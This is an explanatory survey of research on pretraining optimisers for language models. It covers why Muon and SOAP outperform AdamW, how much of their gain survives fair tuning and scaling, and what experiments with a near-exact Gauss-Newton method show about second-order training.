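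In their account of Shampoo without its averages, which also covers Muon, Bernstein and Newhouse measure step length by the spectral norm. This is the update's largest singular value, and it limits how much the layer's output can change for any input of a given length. Raising the weaker patterns to the strength of the strongest one therefore doesn't make the step any longer by this measure. If the gradient has singular values of 10, 1 and 0.1, an update with strengths of 1, 1 and 1 should lower the loss by 10 + 1 + 0.1 = 11.1 units, going by the slopes alone. A plain gradient step with the same largest strength has strengths of 1, 0.1 and 0.01 and should lower it by about 10.1.

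The best update depends on how its size is measured. If a designer instead limits the sum of squared entries, a plain gradient step of the same size as Muon's gains 17.4 units, and Muon's still gains 11.1. The derivation shows which update is best under the spectral norm but doesn't show that the spectral norm is the right measure for a neural network. *Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints* (2025) extends the analysis to a whole training run and proves that Muon implicitly minimises the loss subject to a limit on the largest singular value of the weights. With weight decay, each step adds at most η to that singular value and removes ηλ times its current size, so it can't grow beyond 1/λ.

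Frans, Abbeel and Levine (2025), in *What Really Matters in Matrix-Whitening Optimizers?*, tested whether closeness to the spectral ideal explains performance. They trained a model of 162 million weights for 10,000 steps with several optimisers, tuning the learning rate, weight decay and averaging constants separately for each. In an ideal update, the largest singular value equals the average. The ratio of the largest to the average was close to 1 for Muon, 2 to 3 for SOAP and about 12 for Adam. SOAP still reached a lower loss than Muon, so the ratio alone doesn't determine performance. Giving Muon extra Newton–Schulz rounds didn't close the gap.

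### Variance adaptation

Frans and colleagues attribute the gap to the fact that SOAP, like Adam, divides by typical slope size, while Muon does not. They call this division variance adaptation because it shortens the step where slopes are noisy, and they tested it by comparing three pairs of optimisers that differed mainly in whether they included it. Including it lowered the final loss by 0.024 from Signum (which uses only the signs of the momentum) to Adam, by 0.016 from SPlus (a version of SOAP that uses only signs) to SOAP, and by 0.014 from Muon to AdaMuon. The last gain is nearly as large as the 0.018 difference between Adam and Muon.

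The results below are from Frans and colleagues. The third column gives the steps each method needed to reach the same loss as Adam, as a percentage of Adam's steps.

| Optimiser | Final loss | Steps compared with Adam (%) | Time per step (Adam = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 2.982 | 100 | 1.00 |
| Muon | 2.964 | 80–83 | 1.07 |
| AdaMuon | 2.950 | 74–77 | 1.07 |
| SOAP, refreshed every 100 steps | 2.946 | 71–74 | 1.2 |
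| SOAP, refreshed every 10 steps | 2.939 | 66–68 | 3.1 |

SOAP needs the fewest steps, but AdaMuon takes the least elapsed time, at about 80 per cent of Adam's (the product of the last two columns). The experiment is good evidence that flattening the singular values is only part of what helps. Frans and colleagues leave open why variance adaptation works, and they used only one small model and one dataset.

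### Rare associations

Another explanation is that the weak patterns contain rare facts. *Muon in Associative Memory Learning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyses a model with a single weight matrix that has to link queries to answers, such as "capital of France" to "Paris". Each fact contributes its own pattern to the gradient, with a strength proportional to how often the fact occurs in the data and to how wrong the model still is about it. Under gradient descent, the loss on a fact with frequency p falls as 1/(pt) after t steps, so a fact that is 100 times rarer takes 100 times as many steps to reach the same loss. Muon gives all the patterns the same strength, so the model learns every fact at nearly the same exponential rate.

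Li and colleagues find that when answers are noisy and the frequencies of groups of facts follow a power law, Muon's remaining loss falls roughly as 1/T² over T steps. If the frequency of the i-th group is proportional to 1/i², gradient descent can do no better than about 1/√T. Cutting the remaining loss a hundredfold would then take about ten times as many steps with Muon and 10,000 times as many with gradient descent. Muon would therefore have a better exponent, so its advantage would grow with scale. The researchers report that experiments on artificial data and on a small language model agreed with the theory. But the formulas compare Muon with plain gradient descent, not AdamW, and the analysis leaves out momentum and the noise from using batches.

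In *When and How Does Muon Precondition?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) add batch noise back to the analysis and find that the advantage can disappear. If the noise is equally strong in all directions and much stronger than the signal, Muon's average update is just a rescaled gradient, so adjusting the learning rate of gradient descent would have the same effect. Noise from sampling facts is more structured. A fact that is missing from a batch adds nothing to that batch's gradient, so Muon has no pattern to strengthen. With two facts and no momentum, Chen and colleagues prove that Muon learns both at the same rate only when the batch exceeds about 0.69/p examples, where p is the frequency of the rarer fact. For a fact that appears in one example in a million, the threshold is about 690,000 examples.

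Momentum helps because it averages in gradients from earlier batches. By their formula, a momentum constant of 0.95 reduces sampling noise as much as a batch 39 times larger would, though the older gradients may be out of date. The theory predicts that Muon should gain more from large batches and high momentum, which developers can test. The theory is harder to reconcile with Magakyan and colleagues' finding that Muon can discard the weaker half of its patterns with little harm. If rare facts drive the gain, most of the useful ones must be in the stronger half, at least in small models.

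### Random and inverted singular values

In *Muon is Not That Special* (May 2026), Shumaylov, Da Costa and colleagues dispute the idea that equal singular values matter at all. They present Kaon, which they call an "absurd optimizer". It keeps the gradient's patterns but replaces their singular values with noise-like numbers from a chaotic formula. On small GPT-2-style models, Kaon closely matched Muon's loss.

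They also tested a family of optimisers called Freon, which raises each singular value to the power 1 − 2c. Setting c to 0 gives gradient descent, and 1/2 gives Muon. Above 1/2, the order reverses and the weakest patterns get the largest updates. At c = 2/3, for example, singular values of 10, 1 and 0.1 become about 0.46, 1 and 2.15. This setting was about the best in one of their experiments and again roughly matched Muon. Shumaylov and colleagues prove that steepest descent under the spectral norm, or any other norm that depends only on the singular values, can't produce such an update because it always preserves their order. *Muonᵖ* (2026), by contrast, argues that Muon is too extreme for some uses. It keeps a fractional power of each singular value, so strong patterns still get somewhat larger updates than weak ones.

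Kaon shows that the strengths don't need to be exactly equal, but rough balance may still help. Its random numbers favour no pattern, so over many steps the strong and weak patterns get about the same average update, as they do in Muon. Another experiment also suggests that rough balance helps. When Shumaylov and colleagues removed the strongest patterns from gradient descent and left the others alone, it improved but still fell short of Muon. Matching Muon seems to require both reducing the strongest patterns and raising many of the others.

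Their own explanation for Muon's advantage is that its best step size barely changes during training, so a developer who tunes one learning rate will have nearly the right value throughout. In a simplified regression problem, they chose the best possible step size for each method at every step, and gradient descent beat the momentum-free form of Muon. But the best step size for gradient descent varied too erratically for any practical schedule to follow, while Muon's stayed nearly constant. The evidence comes mostly from this simplified problem, which they concede doesn't describe a GPT-2 layer accurately.

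### Why further gains are hard to predict

Shen and colleagues conclude that "a definitive picture has yet to emerge". In a small test on Shakespeare's text, they found that Muon with a constant learning rate lowered the loss quickly for about 500 steps and then stalled at a relatively high level, which most explanations don't cover. Muon's updates stay the same size however close the weights are to a minimum, so they overshoot near the end. Lowering the learning rate fixes this but gives up some of the early speed. Shen and colleagues suggest switching from Muon to AdamW partway through training.

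The explanations lead to different estimates of how much Muon can still be improved. If Muon helps only because it flattens the singular values, little remains to gain, since its updates are already nearly flat and flattening them more accurately brought no further large gain in tests by Frans and colleagues. If variance adaptation matters about as much as flattening, developers who use plain Muon are missing a gain that AdaMuon already offers. If the benefit comes from learning rare facts, it should increase with batch size, and small experiments may understate it. If it comes from a steady step size, a much simpler update with better step-size control might perform as well, and further work on singular values would be wasted.

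These causes could also overlap, so developers can't add up the gains from each. They also can't extrapolate Muon's advantage to larger models with much confidence until they know whether it depends on the batch, the data or the tuning. Frans and colleagues' best optimisers lowered the loss from 2.98 to 2.94, and they set an open challenge to get below 2.90 under the same conditions. They suspect that this will need ideas "perhaps beyond the abstraction of matrix-whitening".

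## How much of the gain over AdamW survives fair tuning

Moonshot's claim of a twofold gain for Muon was one of many. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2026) lists seven other optimisers whose inventors reported a twofold speed-up over AdamW, and one, Dion, whose inventors reported a threefold speed-up. Most developers nevertheless kept using AdamW. The study, which first appeared in September 2025, measures how much of the gain remains when AdamW is tuned as carefully as its rivals.

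### A baseline with the wrong learning rate

Many earlier comparisons took AdamW's settings, including a peak learning rate of 0.0006, from the recipe for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Wen and colleagues found that changing only the learning rate let AdamW train a model of about 100 million weights up to twice as fast. A new optimiser no better than AdamW could therefore appear twice as fast if its inventors tuned its learning rate but left AdamW's at the GPT-3 value. For one small model in the study, AdamW's best learning rate was 0.008, about 13 times the GPT-3 value.

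Giving both optimisers the same settings doesn't make the comparison fair either. AdamW worked best with a weight decay of about 0.1, while Lion, which uses only the signs of its momentum, needed about 0.6. Kron, a matrix-based optimiser, needed about 0.5, and without that it did not beat AdamW.

A baseline can be weak even after tuning. Sophia's inventors, whose optimizer estimates the diagonal of the Hessian, searched for AdamW's best learning rate. But their code did not fully shuffle the training text, which made that rate much lower than it would otherwise have been. With shuffled text, Wen and colleagues found no significant speed-up from Sophia on models below half a billion weights.

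### Tuning eleven optimisers

The study compares AdamW with Sophia and nine other alternatives. Of the nine, NAdamW, MARS and Cautious are designed to make AdamW's steps less noisy, Lion and Adam-mini use less memory, and Muon, Scion, Kron and SOAP are matrix-based. The models had 130 million, 300 million, 520 million or 1.2 billion weights and were trained on 20 to 160 tokens of text per weight. Twenty tokens per weight is a common rule of thumb known as the Chinchilla ratio.

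AdamW has eight settings, too many to try in every combination. Wen and colleagues changed one setting at a time, tried every value on a list, and kept a new value if it lowered the loss by more than 0.003. They repeated this until no change helped. In one example, AdamW started at a loss of 3.298. Doubling the warm-up, the period in which the learning rate rises from zero, brought the loss to 3.282, and halving the batch brought it to 3.263. The total drop of 0.035 is about twice the gap between Adam and Muon in Frans and colleagues' experiment, so two neglected settings can matter more than the choice of optimiser.

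They ran this search for each optimiser in six combinations of model size and data. For six more, they searched only the settings whose best values had shifted with scale. They then fitted a formula to the twelve results and used it to predict the settings for the 1.2-billion-weight models. As a check, they ran the full search for AdamW at that size, and the predicted settings gave a loss within 0.003 of the best one found.

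The study calculated an optimiser's speed-up over AdamW by fitting a curve of AdamW's loss against tokens for each model size, then reading off how many tokens AdamW would need to match that optimiser's loss. It counted tokens rather than time because good implementations of matrix-based optimisers add less than 10 per cent to the time per step.

### A speed-up that shrinks with model size

No optimiser was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW. Matrix-based optimisers did best on the smallest model, and their speed-ups fell to about 1.3 at 300 and 520 million weights. Methods that scale each weight separately averaged less than 1.2. At 1.2 billion weights, the speed-ups from Muon and SOAP were only about 1.1. NAdamW, which has only a diagonal preconditioner, did about as well, so treating the weight matrix as a whole contributed almost nothing at that size. The remaining speed-up did not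 come with higher benchmark scores. After 193 billion tokens, the AdamW model averaged 67.2 per cent on ten tests and the Muon model 67.0.

For a given model, the speed-up of matrix-based optimisers grew with the number of tokens, whereas it shrank as models gained weights. Muon led up to 80 tokens per weight, but SOAP and Kron overtook it at 160. Wen and colleagues suggest that the running average of squared slopes, which SOAP and Kron keep and Muon doesn't, becomes more useful in long runs. This agrees with Frans and colleagues' finding that variance adaptation matters about as much as flattening the singular values.

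They also fitted scaling laws to 16 runs with AdamW and Muon and extrapolated them to a model with seven billion weights. At 20 tokens per weight, the laws predicted a slightly higher loss for Muon than for AdamW. If so, Muon would have a better constant but a worse exponent, so its gain would shrink as models grow and disappear at the sizes that matter most.

### Why rankings flip late in a run

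Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of training. Until then, noise from the batches keeps the weights bouncing around the nearby point with the lowest loss, and larger steps make them bounce further. Suppose optimiser A has reached a region where the loss would be 3.00 without bouncing, which adds 0.10. Optimiser B has reached a worse region, where the loss would be 3.04, but its smaller steps add only 0.03. B has the lower loss halfway through the run (3.07 against 3.10), but A has the lower loss once the learning rate has fallen close to zero (3.00 against 3.04).

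Wen and colleagues saw loss curves cross, sometimes more than once. Some settings, including certain weight decay values, lowered the loss quickly at first, but then it plateaued. The team recommends comparing only finished runs. A checkpoint at 50 billion tokens from a 100-billion-token run can't replace a finished 50-billion-token run, because its learning rate hasn't yet fallen. The team names Moonshot's study of Muon among those that relied on intermediate checkpoints.

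### A second benchmark with different winners

Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025) studied the same question at about the same time in *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* and got a different ranking. They also compared eleven methods, training 2,900 models of up to 720 million weights in about 30,000 GPU hours. AdEMAMix and MARS, which both scale each weight's update separately, were the best two methods for the largest models.

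AdEMAMix is AdamW with a second, much slower momentum average, so gradients from tens of thousands of steps ago still affect the update. Xu reports the inventors' largest test, in which a model with 1.3 billion weights trained on 101 billion tokens matched an AdamW model trained on 197 billion. Wen and colleagues did not test AdEMAMix, so their ceiling of 1.4 does not cover it.

Wen and colleagues attribute the disagreement largely to batch size. Semenov and colleagues did most of their tuning with batches of 16,000 to 131,000 tokens, while Wen and colleagues never went below 400,000. Small batches give noisy gradients, which favours methods that average the noise away. Batch size can't explain the ranking at 720 million weights, where Semenov and colleagues used a million tokens per batch. Wen and colleagues attribute that ranking to Semenov and colleagues' learning rates of 0.001 to 0.002.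 In their own tests at a similar size, 0.004 to 0.008 worked best.

That explanation comes from one side of the disagreement, but evidence from the other side supports it. Semenov and colleagues tuned their smallest models on runs of 2.1 billion tokens and at first reused those settings for longer runs. When they retuned for 16.8 billion tokens, SOAP and a version of Muon with weight decay on all weights moved closer to AdEMAMix. Both teams were careful and had large budgets, but they disagree about which optimizer is best, partly because they disagree about whether the other team tuned enough.

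### Whether the decline has to continue

The fall from 1.4 to 1.1 could come from the optimisers themselves or from how their settings changed with model size. A setting that is slightly wrong at 100 million weights may be badly wrong at a billion. *Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers* (Volkova, Safaryan and colleagues, 2026) cites Qiu and colleagues (2025), who developed rules for scaling the learning rate and weight decay of matrix-based optimisers and showed that the gains from these optimisers can disappear when the settings are scaled incorrectly.

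Weight decay is a plausible cause of the result in the first benchmark, because the search identified it as a setting to adjust with scale for AdamW but not for Muon. Wen, Dang and colleagues, from the same group, later suspected it too. In a post about their follow-up work, they say they had been looking for a way to keep the speed-ups at larger scale. Their solution, Hyperball, replaces weight decay.

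Weight decay affects training mainly by controlling how fast a weight matrix changes direction. Let ‖W‖ be the length of the matrix, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, and let each step add an update of length ηu, roughly at right angles to W. By Pythagoras's theorem, this raises ‖W‖² by η²u². Weight decay lowers ‖W‖² by about 2ηλ‖W‖². The two effects balance when

‖W‖ = u√(η/2λ)

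and each step then turns the matrix by an angle of about

ηu/‖W‖ = √(2ηλ)

With η = 0.008 and λ = 0.1, the angle is 0.04 radians, or 2.3 degrees. It depends on both settings, and the formula doesn't hold until the length has settled.

Hyperball instead fixes the length of every weight matrix and of every update, so the learning rate sets the angle directly. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (Wen, Dang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Muon with Hyperball gained the equivalent of 20 to 30 per cent in tokens over baselines with weight decay, on models of up to 1.2 billion weights. The best learning rate also changed less as models became wider or deeper. This is good evidence that at least part of the decline was avoidable, but the largest model was no bigger than before, so it doesn't show that the gain lasts at larger sizes.

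The reason for the improvement is also disputed. *Hyperball May Not Be a Free Lunch* (2026) traces Hyperball's behaviour to a larger effective learning rate early in training. If that is the whole explanation, a better learning-rate schedule might give ordinary weight decay some of the same benefit.

### NVIDIA's larger models and batches

Khona and colleagues at NVIDIA, who also produced the repaired SOAP, compared optimizers on models with far more than 1.2 billion weights. One model had 30 billion weights, with 3 billion active for any one token, and trained on 3 trillion tokens. Another had 72 billion weights, with 8 billion active, and trained on 1 trillion tokens. Muon reached a lower loss than AdamW on both, which counts against the predicted crossover at seven billion weights. But this isn't a direct test, because the prediction was for models that use all their weights on every token.

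The clearest advantage was in batch size. On the larger model, Muon used batches of 50 million tokens and finished with a lower loss than AdamW with batches of 25 million. Training on one trillion tokens takes 20,000 steps with the larger batches and 40,000 with the smaller ones, so with enough chips Muon could finish in about half the time, using the same number of tokens. In tests on another 30-billion-weight model, Muon and SOAP remained stable with batches of about 100 million tokens. AdamW lost quality as its batches grew.

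Such large batches may suit these models especially well because most of their weights are in "experts", sub-networks that each process only some of the tokens. The 72-billion-weight model sends each token to 6 of 512 experts, so an average expert processes fewer than 600,000 tokens from a batch of 50 million. Only the shared parts of the model process the full batch.

Scores on standard tests were more mixed than the losses. The figures below are percentages from Khona and colleagues, with the batch size in brackets.

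| Test | 30B, AdamW (25M) | 30B, Muon (25M) | 30B, Muon (75M) | 72B, AdamW (25M) | 72B, Muon (50M) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 73.4 | 73.7 | 74.0 | 74.6 | 74.9 |
| Harder questions (MMLU-Pro) | 54.5 | 58.2 | 55.6 | 57.5 | 59.6 |
| Coding, average | 62.2 | 62.2 | 61.9 | 59.0 | 63.5 |
| Mathematics, average | 79.7 | 82.5 | 81.5 | 84.0 | 80.8 |
| Common sense, average | 81.9 | 82.4 | 82.6 | 82.7 | 83.3 |

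At the same batch size, Muon matched or beat AdamW in every row. On the larger model it gained 4.5 points in coding and lost 3.2 in mathematics. On the 30-billion-weight model, Muon's scores on harder questions and mathematics fell when the batch tripled, although Khona and colleagues write that Muon keeps improving with larger batches.

The tuning was light by the standards of Wen and colleagues. The NVIDIA team relied on Moonshot's rescaling of Muon's updates and used the same learning rate and weight decay for all three optimisers. They acknowledge that they didn't systematically tune ε, the small constant that prevents division by zero, or adapt the gradual increase in batch size to each model. They used that gradual increase only in runs with larger batches, so the 72-billion-weight comparison changed the optimiser, the batch size and the batch schedule together. Some of Muon's lead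 may come from the schedule.

### Constant gains and growing gains

Volkova and colleagues tried to measure how an optimiser's gain changes with scale. They trained more than 250 models of 50 million to 1.5 billion weights on 30 to 200 tokens per weight, using AdamW, Muon, Scion, Shampoo and SOAP. They first fitted a separate scaling law for each optimiser, as Wen and colleagues had done for their prediction at seven billion weights.

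The separate laws were unreliable. The fitted exponent for data was 0.38 for AdamW and 0.27 for Muon, which would mean that AdamW catches up as data grows. But the fitted irreducible loss was 2.11 for AdamW and 1.90 for Muon, which would put Muon permanently ahead. Irreducible loss reflects how unpredictable the text is, which can't depend on the optimiser, so at least one of these two values must be wrong. Over a limited range of sizes, a higher exponent with a larger irreducible loss gives almost the same curve as a lower exponent with a smaller one. Leaving out one run at a time changed some of the fitted constants by almost their full value.

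Volkova and colleagues therefore propose a law in which all the optimisers share their exponents:

L = E + A/(ρ_N N)^a + B/(ρ_D D)^b

They fit E, A, B, a and b to AdamW, and then fit only the factors ρ_N and ρ_D to each of the other optimisers. A ρ_D of 2 means the optimiser learns from each token as if it had seen two. The values of ρ_N were all close to 1, so the optimisers differed mainly in how well they used data. For one family of models, ρ_D was 2.08 for Muon and 2.57 for SOAP. For another, trained on different text, the values were 1.41 and 1.75.

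These factors are well above the 1.1 that Wen and colleagues measured at 1.2 billion weights, and the tuning may partly explain the difference. Volkova and colleagues tuned most settings on their smallest model and adjusted only the learning rate for the larger ones. According to Wen and colleagues, adjusting only the learning rate is enough for Muon, but AdamW also needs new values for warm-up, weight decay and batch size as models grow. AdamW could therefore have been poorly tuned at the larger sizes.

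The shared law can't be used to test whether gains shrink with scale, because it gives every optimiser the same exponents, which makes an optimiser's gain in data a constant factor at every scale. When Volkova and colleagues fitted both kinds of law to models below a billion weights and predicted the loss at 1.5 billion, the shared law had less than half the error of the separate laws. On the runs used for fitting, though, its error for Muon was 6 to 27 times that of Muon's own law, so the exponents may differ. The theoretical part of their paper also gives a simplified problem in which gradient descent with Nesterov momentum has a better exponent than plain gradient descent. Separating a constant gain from a growing or shrinking one would take well-tuned runs over a much wider range of sizes.

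### Tokens, time and tuning

All these speed-ups are measured in tokens, but developers also pay for training time. In Xu's example, an optimiser needs 20 per cent fewer tokens than AdamW but takes 5 per cent longer per step. If AdamW needs 100,000 steps of one second each, the other optimiser needs 80,000 steps of 1.05 seconds at the same batch size, so the run takes 23.3 hours instead of 27.8. The speed-up is 1.25 in tokens but 1.19 in time. If each step took 25 per cent longer, the run would take as long as AdamW's.

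Slower steps can more easily cancel a smaller gain. An optimiser with a speed-up of 1.1 in tokens saves only about 4.5 per cent of the time if its steps take 5 per cent longer, and nothing if they take 10 per cent longer. The overhead that Wen and colleagues could reasonably ignore at a speed-up of 1.4 could therefore cancel the gain they found at 1.2 billion weights. When Volkova and colleagues also fitted their law to running time, SOAP's factor fell from 2.57 to 1.44, though they warn that this figure depends heavily on the hardware and the code.

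Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Muon Actually Win?*, measured data, time and tuning together on a single A100 chip. They trained language models of 17.7 and 33.6 million weights and a small image classifier on two datasets, trying 23 combinations of settings for each optimiser on each task. They then repeated the best combination five times with different random starts, giving AdamW and Muon the same starting weights in each pair of runs.

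With equal data, Muon reached a lower test loss than AdamW in all 20 pairs, by an average of 4.8 and 7.0 per cent for the two language models. With equal training time, AdamW had the lower loss on both language models, by 3.6 per cent on the smaller and 0.7 per cent on the larger, though the second difference could be due to chance. Muon still did better on images, where its gain per example was much larger.

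Muon lost on language because its steps were slow. It processed text at only 38 to 47 per cent of AdamW's speed, so it would have had to match AdamW with fewer than half as many tokens to break even. The batches contained only 4,096 tokens. At that batch size, five Newton–Schulz rounds add about 47 per cent to the arithmetic for a matrix 384 wide, compared with 0.5 per cent for a matrix 4,096 wide and a batch of four million tokens. Akhtar and colleagues used an unoptimised version of Muon and say that their ranking by time does not carry over to larger models. Their result is more relevant to people who train small models on one chip than to large developers.

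They estimated the value of tuning by drawing settings at random from the 23 groups. With one draw, AdamW's average loss over the run was 7.5 per cent above the best in its pool, and Muon's was 13.7 per cent above. With five draws, these gaps fell to 0.4 and 1.7 per cent. On language, Muon's advantage over a whole run at equal data was only 3 to 4 per cent, so a developer who could try only one setting would probably do better with AdamW, while one who could try five could expect to do better with Muon. The estimate depends on which settings were in the pools, but it suggests that comparisons should account for the amount of tuning each optimizer needs.

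### After fine-tuning

Even a fair comparison of losses may not show which optimiser produces the more useful model. After the main training run, called pretraining, developers usually fine-tune a model before releasing it. Fine-tuning means training the model further on a smaller collection of text for a particular purpose. It improves the model on the new material but usually makes it forget some of what it knew.

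Li, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*, tested whether Muon's lead survives fine-tuning. In nearly 600 runs, they pretrained models of 30 to 600 million weights on up to 154 billion tokens. They then fine-tuned these models about 29,000 times on grade-school mathematics, advanced mathematics, instructions and music. For each pretrained model, they plotted the loss on the new material against the loss on the old over a wide range of learning rates. They judged one optimiser better than the other if its models could learn more of the new material while forgetting less of the old.

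Muon always had the lower loss after pretraining, and with little pretraining data it also had the lead after fine-tuning. With more pretraining data, AdamW did better after fine-tuning. On advanced mathematics, AdamW overtook Muon at 320 tokens per weight for the smallest model but at only 10 for the largest, which is half the Chinchilla ratio. The researchers fine-tuned the Muon models with both AdamW and Muon, so a mismatch between the pretraining and fine-tuning optimisers doesn't explain the result. The choice of pretraining settings doesn't explain it either, because AdamW also overtook Muon when they picked the settings that gave the best results after fine-tuning.

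Li and colleagues propose an explanation based on the scores a model gives to possible next tokens. They take the correct token's score, subtract the average score of the wrong tokens, and divide by the standard deviation of the wrong tokens' scores. If the correct token scores 10 and the wrong ones average 2 with a standard deviation of 2, the ratio is 4. A higher ratio means that small disturbances, such as those from fine-tuning, are less likely to give a wrong token the highest score. In their language models, Muon had the higher ratio with little data and AdamW with a lot. They also prove a similar trend for a simple memory with one weight matrix, but only after a single step and with plain gradient descent instead of AdamW.

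The experiments are extensive, but the largest model had 600 million weights, so applying the trend to frontier models means extrapolating much further than Wen and colleagues extrapolated their own trend. DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K2 show that developers can build strong models by pretraining with Muon and then fine-tuning. Neither model has a counterpart pretrained with AdamW, so nobody knows whether AdamW would have produced a better one.

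## An exact second-order method and the limits of higher-order ones

Shampoo, SOAP and Muon use rough or indirect information about curvature, and they improve only modestly on a well-tuned AdamW. Either their approximations lose most of the benefit of using curvature, or the benefit is small even with exact information. To find out which, Abreu and colleagues trained small language models with a close approximation of the exact second-order method, regardless of how long it took. Mathematicians have studied the same question theoretically, by proving how much any method could gain from second, third or higher derivatives on the hardest possible problems.

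### The Gauss-Newton matrix

Newton's method divides the gradient by the Hessian, which for a neural network can contain negative curvature. The Gauss-Newton matrix is a part of the Hessian that can't. Let z be the scores a model gives to the possible next tokens, and let J be the table of slopes of every score with respect to every weight. By the chain rule, the Hessian is a sum of two parts:

H = JᵀCJ + Σₐ rₐ∇²zₐ

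C is the curvature of the loss with respect to the scores, and rₐ is the slope of the loss with respect to score a. The Gauss-Newton matrix, G = JᵀCJ, keeps the curvature of the loss but treats the scores as if they changed linearly with the weights, so it omits the sum that contains the model's own curvature. For a language model's loss, C depends only on the predicted probabilities and never has negative curvature, so G has none either. The omitted sum is small when the predicted probabilities are close to the true ones, because the values of rₐ then average out to nearly zero.

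Consider a model with a single weight w, whose output is w². The correct output is 1, and the loss is half the squared error. At w = 0.4 the output is 0.16 and the loss is 0.35. The Hessian is 6w² − 2, or −1.04, so Newton's method moves the wrong way, to w = −0.25, where the loss is 0.44. Gauss-Newton replaces the curve w² with its tangent at 0.4, which has a slope of 0.8, and moves to w = 1.45, where the tangent reaches 1. This step goes in the right direction but too far, since the model's output there is 2.10 and the loss is 0.61. Half the step leads to w = 0.925 and a loss of 0.01. A line search finds such a step by trying several lengths and keeping the best.

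### A Gauss-Newton step without the matrix

G has as many entries as the full Hessian, so Abreu and colleagues avoid storing it by turning the matrix inversion into a small training problem. The Gauss-Newton update changes the weights by d = −G⁻¹g, which is also the d that minimises

gᵀd + ½dᵀGd

Any method that minimises this expression therefore finds the update. At each outer step, the program replaces the model with its linear approximation around the current weights and the loss with its quadratic approximation. It then runs Muon on this simplified problem for many inner steps, using a fresh batch of text for each. Finally, a line search measures the true loss at five fractions of the proposed change, from all of it down to a quarter, and applies the one with the lowest loss.

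The inner steps need only the product Gd, not G itself. The program computes Jd, which is how much each score would change if the weights moved by d. It multiplies this by C and runs a backward pass to get one number per weight. This takes one more forward pass than an ordinary gradient, or about a third more arithmetic.

The method is not fully exact. Abreu and colleagues found that results improved when each inner loop started from the point the previous one had reached before its line search, and that the choice of inner optimiser also affected results. Neither choice would matter if every inner loop found the true minimum, so a fully exact version might do better.

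### Results at 150 million weights

The experiments compared Gauss-Newton with AdamW, Muon and SOAP on models with 45 million and 150 million weights. In the main test, each method trained the larger model to a loss of 3.25 with batches far larger than its critical batch size. The table shows the step counts and batch sizes from Abreu and colleagues, and the last column is the product of the two.

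| Method | Steps to a loss of 3.25 | Tokens per step | Total tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gauss-Newton | 54 | 240 million | 13 billion |
| Gauss-Newton, layer by layer | 78 | 120 million | 9.4 billion |
| SOAP | 292 | 240 million | 70 billion |
| Muon | about 860 | 40 million | about 35 billion |

Gauss-Newton needed 5.4 times fewer steps than SOAP. Abreu and colleagues also report a 16-fold gain over Muon in the main text. Their abstract gives only the 5.4-fold gain over "strong baselines like SOAP and Muon", which understates the gap to Muon.

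The layer-by-layer version ignores how weights in different layers interact. It builds a separate approximation for each layer while holding the others fixed, then merges the updates and runs one line search. It needed only 1.4 times as many steps as the full method, with batches half the size. Shampoo and SOAP also treat each layer separately, so they probably lose more performance by compressing the curvature within each layer into two small matrices than by ignoring interactions between layers.

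Gauss-Newton's advantage depended heavily on batch size. When every method trained on the same 3 billion tokens, Gauss-Newton and SOAP performed about equally with batches of up to 4 million tokens, and Gauss-Newton did better only with larger ones. With batches of 120 million tokens, which allowed only about 20 steps, Gauss-Newton still reached a loss of 3.45, while AdamW ended above 4.4. AdamW had reached 3.4 with batches of 1.2 million tokens.

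Abreu and colleagues also tested a "prox-linear" version that keeps the exact loss instead of its quadratic approximation. It performed almost the same as Gauss-Newton, so the third and higher derivatives of the loss with respect to the scores added little. But both versions treat the model as linear between outer steps, so the experiment doesn't show whether a method could gain from using the curvature of the model itself, which accounts for most of a deep network's complexity.

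### What the 54 steps contain

Each inner Muon step used 128 sequences of 1,024 tokens, or 131,072 tokens. A batch of 240 million tokens therefore contained about 1,830 inner steps, and the 54 outer steps contained about 99,000. The inner steps must run one after another because each starts from the result of the last. SOAP's 292 steps have no inner steps, so with enough chips, a developer could process each batch all at once. Gauss-Newton needed about 340 times as many consecutive gradient computations as SOAP to reach the same loss.

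Ordinary Muon with batches of 131,072 tokens would do at least as well if it took as many steps as the method's inner loop. Abreu and colleagues call this the upper bound for their method, because the inner loop is Muon run on an approximation of the loss. Anyone who can run 99,000 consecutive steps would do better to use Muon directly.

The apparent saving in tokens in the table comes from the choice of batch size. SOAP needed 70 billion tokens because its batches were far larger than it could use efficiently. In a related test with a target loss of 3.4, SOAP's step count hardly fell once batches exceeded about 12 million tokens. With batches of up to 4 million tokens, which SOAP uses efficiently, Gauss-Newton had little or no advantage.

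Abreu and colleagues describe their implementation as roughly 1.5 times slower than standard training. That is plausible for a single inner step, but the running times in their appendix suggest a much larger difference. In the batch-size experiments at 150 million weights, the standard optimisers took 6 to 20 hours on one H100 chip, while Gauss-Newton took one to three days on four. Gauss-Newton therefore used about 15 times as much chip time, whether we compare the low ends of these ranges or the high ends. Better software could probably narrow the gap.

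The step counts also exclude a warm-up. Every run began from a model that AdamW had already trained on about 150 million tokens, 5 per cent of the Chinchilla amount. If the warm-up used batches of a million tokens, it took 150 steps, nearly three times the 54 that followed. Including those steps for both methods would reduce the advantage over SOAP from a factor of 5.4 to about 2.2.

So the experiment shows no saving in time or compute, and Abreu and colleagues don't claim to have built a practical optimiser. They measured how often the linear approximation of the model has to be renewed, and 54 times is surprisingly few. In *Adam, Gauss–Newton, and What's Left on the Table for Second-Order Preconditioning*, a talk based partly on this work, Kakade (2025) calls full Gauss-Newton an "oracle" for studying pretraining. The saving in steps could become a saving in time if someone found a way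 to compute nearly the same update without a long inner loop, but nobody has yet shown that this is possible.

### Why curvature helps more with large batches

Dang, Wen and Malladi offer an explanation for the dependence on batch size in *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size* (2026). They study a quadratic loss with random gradient noise that averages out as the batch grows. Newton's method divides the gradient by the curvature, which enlarges the steps in flat directions. In a direction with a curvature of 0.01, it multiplies both the slope and the noise by 100.

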